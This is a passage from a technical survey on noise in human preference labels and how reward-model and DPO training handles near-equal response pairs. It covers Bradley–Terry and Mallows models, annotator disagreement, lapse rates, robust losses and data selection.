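The best evidence on how label noise changes as the quality gap approaches zero comes from Chatbot Arena, though it concerns language models rather than single responses. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million of its votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Their explanation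 is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters compare those details and choose more easily.

This departs from Bradley–Terry in the same direction as the Mallows model, which also predicts fewer errors for close neighbours, but the departure is much smaller than the Mallows model predicts. If "1.37 times as decisive" means that the log-odds are 1.37 times as large, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 56.8%, whereas the Mallows model at φ = 0.5 predicts 66.7% for any two neighbours. Two equally good models would also still split the votes evenly, because multiplying log-odds of zero gives zero. The effect also depends on how closely related the models being compared are, which is not a factor in the Mallows model.

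We can't measure the error rate for near-equal responses directly from votes between two models. If each model wins half the votes, every pair of answers might be a toss-up, or each model might write the clearly better answer half the time. To distinguish these cases, several people have to judge the same two answers, or one person has to judge them more than once.

*SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature. In a repeat test, experts rejudged pairs they had judged at least two weeks earlier, and the paper concludes that their preferences stayed stable. The test used 100 randomly chosen questions from each discipline, so it mixed pairs that were close in quality with pairs that were far apart, and its overall result is only weak evidence about near-equal pairs.

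Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65.0% of the time and favoured whichever answer came first 30.0% of the time. They note that even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. A limited literature search found no study in which the same human annotators judged a set of deliberately near-equal pairs more than once.

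The same search found no study that fits a Mallows error curve to human preference labels. The closest match was by Chen and colleagues, who use Mallows formulas to train language models. Even if a formula produced a better model, that wouldn't show that annotators' errors follow it, because the formula also changes how much each label affects training.

A direct test of the ceiling could be small. Researchers would choose near-equal pairs without using the votes they plan to analyse, for example pairs on which other annotators had split evenly, and then collect 22 new votes on each. If the error rate is 50%, about 17% of the pairs should split 11–11, compared with 5% if it is 33.3%. About ten pairs would usually be enough to tell these two rates apart using the full distribution of votes, provided that all the pairs have the same error rate and the annotators' errors are independent. Measuring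 how the error rate changes as the quality gap approaches zero would require more pairs.

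## Why do annotators disagree about responses that are far apart?

Annotators often disagree about very different responses because they want different things from an answer, such as brevity or detail. Some also label carelessly. A Mallows model with one central ranking treats both kinds of disagreement as errors and predicts that they become rare as responses move apart, but in practice both can remain common. Giving each group of annotators its own central ranking accounts for differences in taste, but requires data that most preference datasets don't contain.

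### What divides annotators

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, which Jha also used, four annotators compared each pair and could call it a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs separately for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a 1-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

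One study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 called a pair of responses "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Because the definition excludes pairs on which nobody felt strongly, the study provides little evidence about near-equal pairs.

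Agreement was low in both datasets, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the level expected by chance. HelpSteer3-Preference had a much higher kappa (0.890), but its creators had filtered the labels for agreement. Zhang and colleagues instead restored the high-disagreement pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 omits.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

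| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
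| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One unclear prompt was for the language model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described what such a server does, while the other displayed a command prompt, ready for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of cases, and they conclude from this that most disagreement reflects taste. Taste plausibly explains many of these pairs, but the coding can't show how many. The coders inferred the causes from the texts and coded only diverging pairs. Nearly any two responses differ in length or format, so the coders might have found the same differences in pairs on which everyone agreed. None of the ten categories covers careless labelling, since the "errors" category refers to mistakes in the responses.

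Zhang and colleagues' reward models provide better evidence that strong disagreement isn't confined to near-equal pairs. One model, trained on HelpSteer2 scores combined by majority vote, put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most of them called a tie. When annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was 1.34. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify these strongly split pairs, and every standard reward model they tried did slightly worse than guessing. This is partly because, by definition, a near-equal pair that produces only slight preferences can't count as strongly split.

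### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose that 70% of annotators favour short answers and 30% favour long ones, and that each annotator contradicts her own preference 5% of the time. If they compare a 50-word answer with a 350-word answer, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks the short one is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

Two annotators chosen at random then disagree with probability 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 44%. The rate is 9.5% for two annotators from the same group and 90.5% for two from different groups.

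A Mallows model with one central ranking would rank the short answer first and treat the other 32% of labels as errors. With only these two responses, that gives φ = 0.47. The Bradley–Terry model would estimate a score difference of 0.75. Both models would place the responses fairly close together, although nearly every annotator has a firm preference. Making the long answer longer would hardly reduce the disagreement. Even if annotators always followed their own preferences, two of them would disagree 42% of the time.

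Asking each annotator the same question twice would show whether they disagree mainly because they hold different rankings or because they make random errors. In this example, an annotator gives the same answer both times with probability 90.5%. If everyone instead shared one ranking and made independent errors 32% of the time, that probability would be 56%.

### Mixtures of Mallows models

A mixture of Mallows models gives each group its own central ranking. Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, write it for k groups as

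P(ranking) = w₁ × M₁(ranking) + … + w_k × M_k(ranking)

Each w is a group's share of the population, and each M is a Mallows model whose rankings scatter around that group's central ranking. For simplicity, every group has the same φ.

Suppose the annotators in the example now rank several responses of different lengths. The 70% group's central ranking runs from shortest to longest, the 30% group's is the reverse, and φ is 0.5 for both. The next table shows how often two randomly chosen annotators would disagree.

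| Rank distance | Everyone shares one central ranking | 70% and 30% have opposite rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 49% |
| 2 | 36% | 48% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 5 | 12% | 44% |

Within each group, the error rate falls from 33% for neighbours to 7% at distance 5, as the Mallows model predicts. When the groups are combined, distance has almost no effect on the error rate. A researcher who didn't know about the groups might conclude that the Mallows model is a poor description of how people judge, when the only mistake was to assume that everyone shares one central ranking.

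The groups can be impossible to detect if each vote comes from a different person. Mao and Wu repeat an example from Awasthi and colleagues in which two equal groups have exactly opposite rankings. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone voted by tossing a coin. Two comparisons from each person can distinguish these cases. If the people who prefer A to B nearly all prefer C to D, and the others nearly all prefer D to C, their votes can't be random.

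Mao and Wu prove that, without noise, two comparisons per person are enough to identify up to three groups, and three comparisons are enough for up to seven. Noise makes the groups much harder to separate. When φ is close to 1, halving its distance from 1, for example by raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, roughly quadruples the number of rankings needed to find one central ranking. With two or three equally large groups, the same change increases the number about sixteenfold.

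Preference datasets often have enough labels from each annotator, but too few on the same responses. Annotators labelled about 225 examples each in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2. These examples came from many different prompts, while a Mallows mixture describes rankings of one fixed set of items. Crispino and colleagues could sort their 46 listeners into three groups because all of them judged the same 12 sounds. Doing this with preference labels would require many annotators to rank the same responses to the same prompt. Researchers could instead assume that someone who likes short answers to one prompt likes them for others too, but they would then have to measure length, which would explain the preference without rank distance.

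### When quality has several dimensions

Annotators can also disagree when one response is more accurate and the other is clearer. Suppose response A scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, while B scores 4 for accuracy and 8 for clarity. An annotator who gives accuracy 70% of the weight prefers A by 7.2 to 5.2. One who gives clarity 70% of the weight prefers B by 6.8 to 4.8. With equal weights, both responses score 6.

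If the two types of annotator are equally common, the votes split evenly and the Bradley–Terry model gives A and B the same score. It would also give equal scores to two copies of one response that differ by a comma. A and B are near-equal only on average, since they are far apart on both dimensions and every annotator clearly prefers one. Strength ratings could distinguish the two cases. We would expect some annotators to rate A "significantly better" and others to rate B "significantly better", but we would expect ties or slight preferences for the copies.

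Annotators may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Asking an annotator again would not reveal this, because she could apply her own meaning consistently. Clearer instructions might remove such disagreement, but they would not change what people want from an answer.

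### Do people's preferences go in circles?

Several dimensions can also produce cycles. Suppose three responses rank as follows:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Vividness | C | A | B |
| Detail | B | C | A |

Response A may beat response B on rigour and vividness, while B beats response C on rigour and detail, and C beats A on vividness and detail. An annotator who always picks the response that is better on more qualities will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle but not a mistake. *ELSPR* (2025) uses a similar example to explain cycles in AI judges' choices, and also attributes cycles to responses too similar to tell apart. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a method for cleaning preference data, gives conflicts between groups of annotators as another cause.

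Neither one central ranking nor one set of scores can represent a cycle. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score. They then look near-equal, although the vote on every pair is decisive. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, add a cyclic part to the model:

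log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + cyclic part

In this example, the scores are equal, and the cyclic part is 1 for each pair in the direction of the cycle. Researchers found strong evidence of cycles in data on dominance among animals.

In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed tests that detect cycles more reliably than the classical method of Kendall and Smith, and found cycles among American professional basketball teams. The tests are mainly for numerical results, such as winning margins, but they discuss extending them to simple wins and losses. The tests need at least three items that have all been compared with one another, so they can't be used on datasets with two responses per prompt.

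Much of the recent evidence on text comes from AI judges, not people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that judges' choices among long answers formed cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if most choices favour A over B and B over C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as the larger of those two. The Bradley–Terry model and a Mallows model with one central ranking both imply this condition. The test rejected it for nearly every combination of language model and dataset, and several orderings predicted the choices better than one.

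But people with consistent preferences can fail this test as a group, and one person can fail it if her preferences change. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an imaginary academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days. For each meeting, her student offers her two of three possible places, and she picks the closer one. Over many meetings, she picks the first place over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each two thirds of the time, even though on any given day she could rank all three by distance. Three equal groups of annotators, each with one of her three daily rankings, would produce the same pattern.

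Regenwetter and colleagues instead test whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. For every three items, it must be true that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The academic's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so they pass. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time would fail, because her total is 1.1, although her choices seem more orderly.

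They applied this approach to 107 datasets from earlier studies of choice, some of which used options designed to provoke cycles. Only 12 datasets fell outside the limits, 4 of them by a statistically significant amount, which is about as many as we would expect by chance at the 5% level they used. This is strong evidence that apparent cycles are often compatible with consistent rankings that vary between people or over time. It doesn't show the same for preference labels, which these studies did not include. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies this kind of test to language models.

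A mixture of Mallows models always passes Regenwetter and colleagues' test, because it is a mixture of rankings, but it can still produce cyclic majorities. For example, if three equal groups of annotators have the central rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and φ is 0.5, then 52.4% of annotators prefer A to B, and the same percentage prefer B to C and C to A.

Labels for near-equal responses can form cycles even when nobody has a preference. If someone tosses a coin to label each pair among three responses, the labels will form a cycle 25% of the time. The cycle rates that *LFQA-HP-1M* found for AI judges are all lower, so they don't prove that the judges had cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that small samples often show false majority cycles when choices are close to 50–50, especially if people can't say they are indifferent. Convincing evidence of cycles in preference labels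 would therefore require the same annotators to judge the same three responses repeatedly, with ties allowed.

### Careless answers

Annotators sometimes choose the wrong response however obvious the right one is. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this in an early system trained on human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and took three to five seconds to answer an average question. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Half of the random answers would be right by luck, so the error rate could never fall below 5%:

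error rate = 0.9 × Bradley–Terry error rate + 0.05

| Score difference | Bradley–Terry | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% |

This share of random answers is called the lapse rate. It makes no difference when two responses are equal, but causes nearly all the errors when they are very far apart. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of 10% without explaining why, and estimates the rate from the labels instead.

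Even a 10% lapse rate could account for many of the splits that Zhang and colleagues found. If every pair in MultiPref had one response that all careful annotators significantly preferred, at least one of the four annotators would still choose the other response in 18.5% of pairs. If half of those wrong answers were "significantly better", 9.6% of pairs would have strong preferences in both directions, close to the 11% in the data. This is an extreme case, since many real pairs have no such clear winner, but it means that the number of split pairs alone isn't enough to show that taste is the main cause.

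How the votes split would be more informative. Lapses at this rate would cause a 2–2 split in only 1.4% of pairs, compared with 28% in the example with short and long answers. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual labels for both datasets, so other researchers could count the even splits among strong preferences.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why careless annotators are hard to identify. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. If p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first response and q is the chance that an expert does, then

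P(annotator and expert agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

When p and q are both 95%, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of pairs agrees 82.4% of the time. When p and q are both 55%, they agree with the expert 50.5% and 50.4% of the time. In three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, most pairs had no clear winner, and an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to detect carelessness reliably.

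They suggest showing annotators some pairs twice instead. They model the chance of getting the same answer as

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ is the chance that a careful annotator's second answer is effectively a guess. When participants in the repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had first called one response "much better", they chose the same side again 73.9% of the time. Under the formula, they could have guessed on 52% of pairs and been perfectly consistent on the rest, or they could always have been careful, with a δ of 52%. Repeating pairs therefore measures carelessness only if δ is known or small. Liu and colleagues expect it to be small, but they use the same δ for every pair, whereas we expect even careful annotators to change their minds more often about near-equal responses. The formula also doesn't account for answers that changed to a tie.

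Recent projects report how much work they discarded, which is not the same as a lapse rate because some of the discarded answers were probably careful and some careless ones probably remain. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports removing 151 of 972 judgments (15.5%) because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, reports removing more than 350 annotators who failed several quality checks. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persisted even among annotators who passed attention checks.

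Their data on harmful prompts come closer to measuring errors at large gaps. The researchers selected four pairs of similar prompts in which they judged one prompt more harmful. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), an annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points lower than the other on a 100-point scale. But these were ratings of single prompts, and some annotators may have disagreed with the researchers about which was worse.

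A limited literature search found no recent study that directly measures the lapse rate in human preference labels. Researchers could estimate it by mixing in pairs where one response is gibberish. If annotators chose the gibberish 5% of the time, the lapse rate would be about 10%. With 1,000 independent checks, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. It would be valid only if annotators treated these pairs like any others, which is doubtful if they recognise them as checks.

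## How should reward model training treat labels on near-equal responses?

A reward model should learn from labels on near-equal responses that the quality gap is small. The standard Bradley–Terry loss achieves this when there are enough labels to estimate each gap. With one label per pair, or with votes reduced to a majority, the same loss can train the model to strongly prefer a response that won by chance. Developers can correct the loss for label errors, drop close pairs or record them as ties. Recording ties has generally done better than forcing a winner in tests of these options, though most of the tests used automated judges instead of people.

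### Split votes, single labels and majorities

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences. Each label pushes the score gap toward the chosen response, with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model assigned to the opposite label. When the scores are equal, the strength is 0.5 whichever response the annotator chose. If half of the annotators choose each response, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at zero, which is correct for a near-equal pair.

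If each pair of near-equal responses has only one label, a large reward model could memorise thousands of nearly random labels as real preferences, unless similar pairs elsewhere in the data have opposite labels. When n labels inform the estimate of the same small reward gap, the standard error of the learned gap is about 2/√n, or 0.2 for 100 labels and 0.9 for five.

A label on a close pair gives almost no evidence about which response is better, but it gives the most information about the size of the gap between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one label is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the annotator picks the better response. This is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so measuring a gap of 3 takes five or six labels to match the precision that one label gives for a gap near zero.

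Taking a majority vote exaggerates gaps. Suppose five annotators each prefer A with probability 55%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.20. The majority prefers A 59.3% of the time, so a reward model trained on majority labels learns a gap of 0.38. A true gap of 1 becomes 1.95. The order of the responses is still right, but the size of the gap affects how far the language model moves. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give a formula for the language model that DPO would ideally produce. Training multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by

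(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the trained model stays to its starting point. At β = 0.1, a preference of 55% multiplies the ratio by 7, and the majority's 59.3% multiplies it by 43. An even split leaves it unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref and another on every label. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, the first gave its favoured response a 66% chance on average, and the second gave it 58%. But training on every label also lowered the figure for pairs with an agreed winner, from 79% to 67%. In log-odds, both figures fell by about half. Most of the improvement on ties therefore came from a general drop in confidence, with little sign that the second model was better at recognising ties.

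### When labels flip at a constant rate

Some errors don't depend on the gap. If each label flips with probability ε after the annotator has made a Bradley–Terry choice, the chance that it favours the better response is

ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(Δ)

where Δ is the quality gap and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. A flip rate of 10% is equivalent to a lapse rate of 20%. The label can then never be right more than 90% of the time, so a reward model that ignores flips can't learn a gap above log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

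| True gap | Label favours the better response | Gap learned with the standard loss | Gap learned with the conservative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 86.2% | 1.83 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 2.14 | 1.49 |

Flipping labels at a constant rate does little harm to near-equal pairs, whose labels were already close to random. It shrinks small reward gaps by a fifth and large ones by more than half.

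The conservative loss in the last column mixes the ordinary loss for the recorded label with the loss for its opposite:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label) + ε × loss(opposite label)

This stops a model from becoming too sure of any single label, but it shrinks the gaps a second time. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) points out that it leaves the log-odds biased, and subtracts the opposite loss instead:

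robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the flip rate ε is 10% and the reward model scores A higher than B by 1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for a label favouring A and 1.313 for a label favouring B. The robust loss is 0.188 for a label favouring A and 1.438 for a label favouring B. If the unflipped label would favour A, the recorded label favours A 90% of the time, so the average robust loss is 0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438 = 0.313. This equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label, so with enough data the reward model learns the true gap.

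The correction makes training noisier, because the robust loss varies more from label to label. The difference between the losses for the two possible labels grows by a factor of 1.25 at ε = 10% and 5 at ε = 40%. At ε = 50% the formula divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values of 5–20% cover most real annotation. The names also cause confusion, as *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the conservative formula under the robust formula's name.

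Both losses assume the same flip rate ε for every pair, on top of the errors that the Bradley–Terry model already predicts for close pairs. A team that sets ε to its annotators' overall error rate therefore counts some errors twice. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and err on 16% of pairs, the robust loss with ε = 16% learns a reward gap of 0.75 when the true gap is 0.5. For true gaps above about 1.7, the loss has no minimum, so the learned gap grows without limit. Estimating ε only from pairs with an obvious winner would be safer, because almost all errors on those pairs are flips.

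*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate differ between pairs, which could represent annotators who make more mistakes on close pairs. But votes alone can't distinguish a high flip rate from a small reward gap. If 60% of annotators choose A, the gap could be 0.4 with no flips or 2 with a flip rate of 37%. The method has to learn from other features of the pair which explanation is more likely.

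### Training without an exact error curve

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make the weaker assumption that an annotator labels a pair correctly with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the quality gap and ξ can be any function that rises with Δ and stays between 50% and 100%. The Bradley–Terry curve meets these conditions, and so does the Mallows curve if rank distance replaces the quality gap. A constant error rate does not, because accuracy has to rise with the gap.

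They argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. If its only use is to pick the best of several responses, stretching or squeezing the scores changes nothing. Their guarantee starts from a reward model that matches at least 1 − δε of the labels, where ε is now a small number below 0.15 and δ is below 1. It then orders at least this share of pairs correctly:

1 − 4ε − κ − δ

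Here κ is the share of pairs on which annotators are not accurate enough. With ε = 0.05, they have to be right 97.3% of the time, so every near-equal pair counts towards κ.

Real preference labels are too noisy for this guarantee. No reward model can match new labels more often than the annotators match the true order. If annotators err on 16% of pairs, about the rate OpenAI's agreement figures implied, δε must be at least 0.16, but the limits on δ and ε don't allow that. Even if κ were zero, the guarantee would be better than chance only if annotators erred on fewer than about 1.6% of pairs.

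A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. If labels are right more than half the time at every reward gap, then with unlimited data, the reward model that matches the most labels orders every pair correctly. Ordering a pair wrongly lowers the model's agreement with that pair's labels by 2ξ − 1, where ξ is the probability that a label is right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is 5 percentage points at a gap of 0.1. Under the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, it is 33 points for any two responses next to each other in the ranking, however similar. Paying for labels on close pairs to learn their order would therefore be worthwhile if the Mallows model were right, but mostly a waste of money if Bradley–Terry is right.

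Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry loss with an alternative that treats each response separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. They used existing reward models instead of human annotators to label the responses, and added errors according to σ(βΔ), where a higher β means more accurate labels. Error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. They judged each trained reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses. With 40,000 labels, the Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the alternative's performance fell less as errors increased.

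They also scored ten responses to each prompt and compared training on the two middle-ranked responses with training on the best and worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often hardly improved the choice of response. Randomly chosen pairs had similar average gaps in score, so ordinary datasets may have the same problem. Comparing responses to different prompts helped substantially because the gaps were larger, though people may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good proof. But the simulated errors followed a Bradley–Terry curve, so these experiments can't show whether human errors do.

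### What MallowsPO changes

MallowsPO, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues built on the two Mallows formulas, instead changes the loss from prompt to prompt. It replaces rank distance with s, the difference between two responses' implicit rewards as defined in DPO. A response's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained language model to its probability under the starting model.

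In the θ version, the loss is

loss = −log σ(−2 log φ × s)

where each prompt has its own φ. The weight −2 log φ is 3.2 at φ = 0.2, 1.4 at φ = 0.5 and 0.2 at φ = 0.9. At φ = 0.61 it equals 1, which gives ordinary DPO. Training therefore starts more slowly on prompts where people disagree.

The weight also changes where training ends. If 73% of annotators choose A, the loss is lowest when s equals 1 divided by the weight, so s is 0.3 at φ = 0.2 and 4.7 at φ = 0.9. With enough labels per pair, training would eventually move the language model further on a contentious prompt than on a less contentious one with the same split of votes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues show that the weight is equivalent to changing how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point on each prompt.

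Because φ is unknown, they estimate it from the language model's uncertainty about the next token, a word or part of a word:

1. At each position in the two responses, they calculate the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and highest if every token is equally likely.
2. They average these entropies and divide by the maximum possible value.
3. They take the negative logarithm and rescale it so that the average over the dataset is 1.

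The rescaled number replaces −2 log φ. It is high for "What is the capital of Kentucky?" and low for "How do you get over a fear?" For film reviews, nearly all values were between 0.8 and 1.2, so the loss was almost the same as DPO's. The estimate matched the true φ in a simulation with artificial rankings. But entropy also rises when a model can phrase one answer that everyone would accept in many ways.

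The φ version replaces the number of ranks in the Mallows pairwise formula with s, which makes the curve jump at zero. As the gap shrinks toward zero, the probability of choosing the better response approaches 1/(1 − φ) − 1/(−log φ). At φ = 0.5 this is 2 − 1.443, or 55.7%, whereas the formula for the complete curve gives 50% when s is exactly zero.

DPO normally starts at this point. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that s is zero for every pair at the first update if the trained model is still identical to the reference model. Gradient-based training uses the slope of the curve and ignores the jump. Just beside zero, a label pushes with a strength of 0.20 on one side and 0.26 on the other, compared with 0.5 in DPO. The jump also makes the best-fitting gap zero for any vote split between 44.3% and 55.7%. This might usefully stop a language model from learning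 from tiny majorities, but it would also hide small preferences that are real.

In tests on dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the θ version's responses to DPO's 57.7% of the time with β = 0.1 and 50.7% with β = 0.5. For the φ version, the figures were 53.3% and 54.3%. When used to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MallowsPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat quality, from 42.6% to 43.1%. This gain is smaller than the standard deviations, which were about 0.8 points. Adding the weight to SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised the rate from 50.0% to 51.9%.

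These gains don't show whether errors fall with distance as the Mallows model predicts. The θ version has the same logistic curve as Bradley–Terry, so any benefit comes from weighting prompts differently. The Llama training data also paired the best and worst of five responses, which leaves out most near-equal pairs. A small simulation with five options and no prompts comes closer to testing the φ curve. In that simulation, the φ version was less likely than DPO to settle on a single option after 16 comparisons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list the reason for MallowsPO's advantage as an open question.

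### Do small-gap pairs help or hurt?

Many developers discard close pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues quote Meta's account of training Llama 3 with DPO only on pairs in which annotators rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. Qwen2's developers used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses.

In several experiments, models learned more from pairs of responses with larger gaps in score. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three training sets of 5,000 pairs each, in which the two responses' scores from automated judges differed by 1, by 2, or by at least 3. The trained models satisfied 80.9%, 82.9% and 83.2% of the constraints in SysBench, a test of following instructions, so most of the improvement came from raising the difference from 1 to 2. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), training on pairs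 whose rewards were one and two standard deviations above the average gave a win rate of 34.6%, well below the rate for pairs with larger gaps, but no type of pair made the model worse than it was before DPO. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found that image generators trained best on the pairs with the largest gaps, second best on all pairs, and worst on the pairs with the smallest gaps.

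The standard loss doesn't depend on how much a mistake matters. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example in which the model assigns the correct order a probability of 50% for a pair with a large gap and 8% for a pair with a negligible one. The loss weights each pair by the probability given to the wrong order, here 0.50 and 0.92, so the pair with the negligible gap has nearly twice the influence. The paper proposes weighting each pair by its gap, which requires a trustworthy measure of the gap.

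Filtering also shrinks the dataset. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 points on a scoring rubric cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The sweep had no unfiltered run. A team that compared only these settings couldn't tell whether a change in performance came from larger gaps or from less data.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They trained reward models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. Across four datasets, these models scored 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points higher on the RewardBench test than models trained on a random 10%. Compared with models trained on all the data, they scored slightly higher for SHP, the only human-labelled dataset (70.6% against 70.1%), and lower for the other three.

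But the pairs they selected were not necessarily near-equal. They subtracted the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's and kept the sign, so the "smallest" gaps were the most negative. They therefore started with pairs where the selecting model gave a much higher implicit reward to the response that the annotator had rejected. Some of these labels may be mistakes, but others may be the most useful for training.

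Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, explain much of the conflict by separating two gaps. The explicit gap is the difference between a reward model's scores for the responses. The implicit gap measures how strongly the language model in training already distinguishes them. A pair is most useful when the explicit gap is large and the implicit gap is small, because there is then a clear difference that the model has yet to learn. They rank pairs by

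explicit gap − implicit gap

ignoring the sign of each gap. In one of their examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 and the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Keeping the signs would give this pair a very high rating of 11.7, while ignoring them gives 0.7. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure beat a random 40% by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 for one language model and 6.2 for another. It also beat selecting by either gap alone.

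Pairs with small explicit gaps therefore usually hurt training, while pairs with small implicit gaps can help. Reward models or other automated judges supplied most of the labels in these experiments, and their errors on close pairs may differ from people's. In the closest evidence from human labels, Gooding and Mansoor found that training on pairs with a range of agreement levels worked better than training on the pairs with the highest agreement. This suggests that dropping every close pair would be a mistake.

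### Ties and margins

Suppose one annotator slightly prefers A to B and nobody else judges the pair. The next table shows the gap that minimizes the loss for each way of using this label.

| Treatment of the label | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard loss | No limit |
| Standard loss with a fixed margin | No limit |
| Robust loss | No limit |
| Conservative loss, ε = 10% | 2.2 |
| Recorded as 75% for A | 1.1 |
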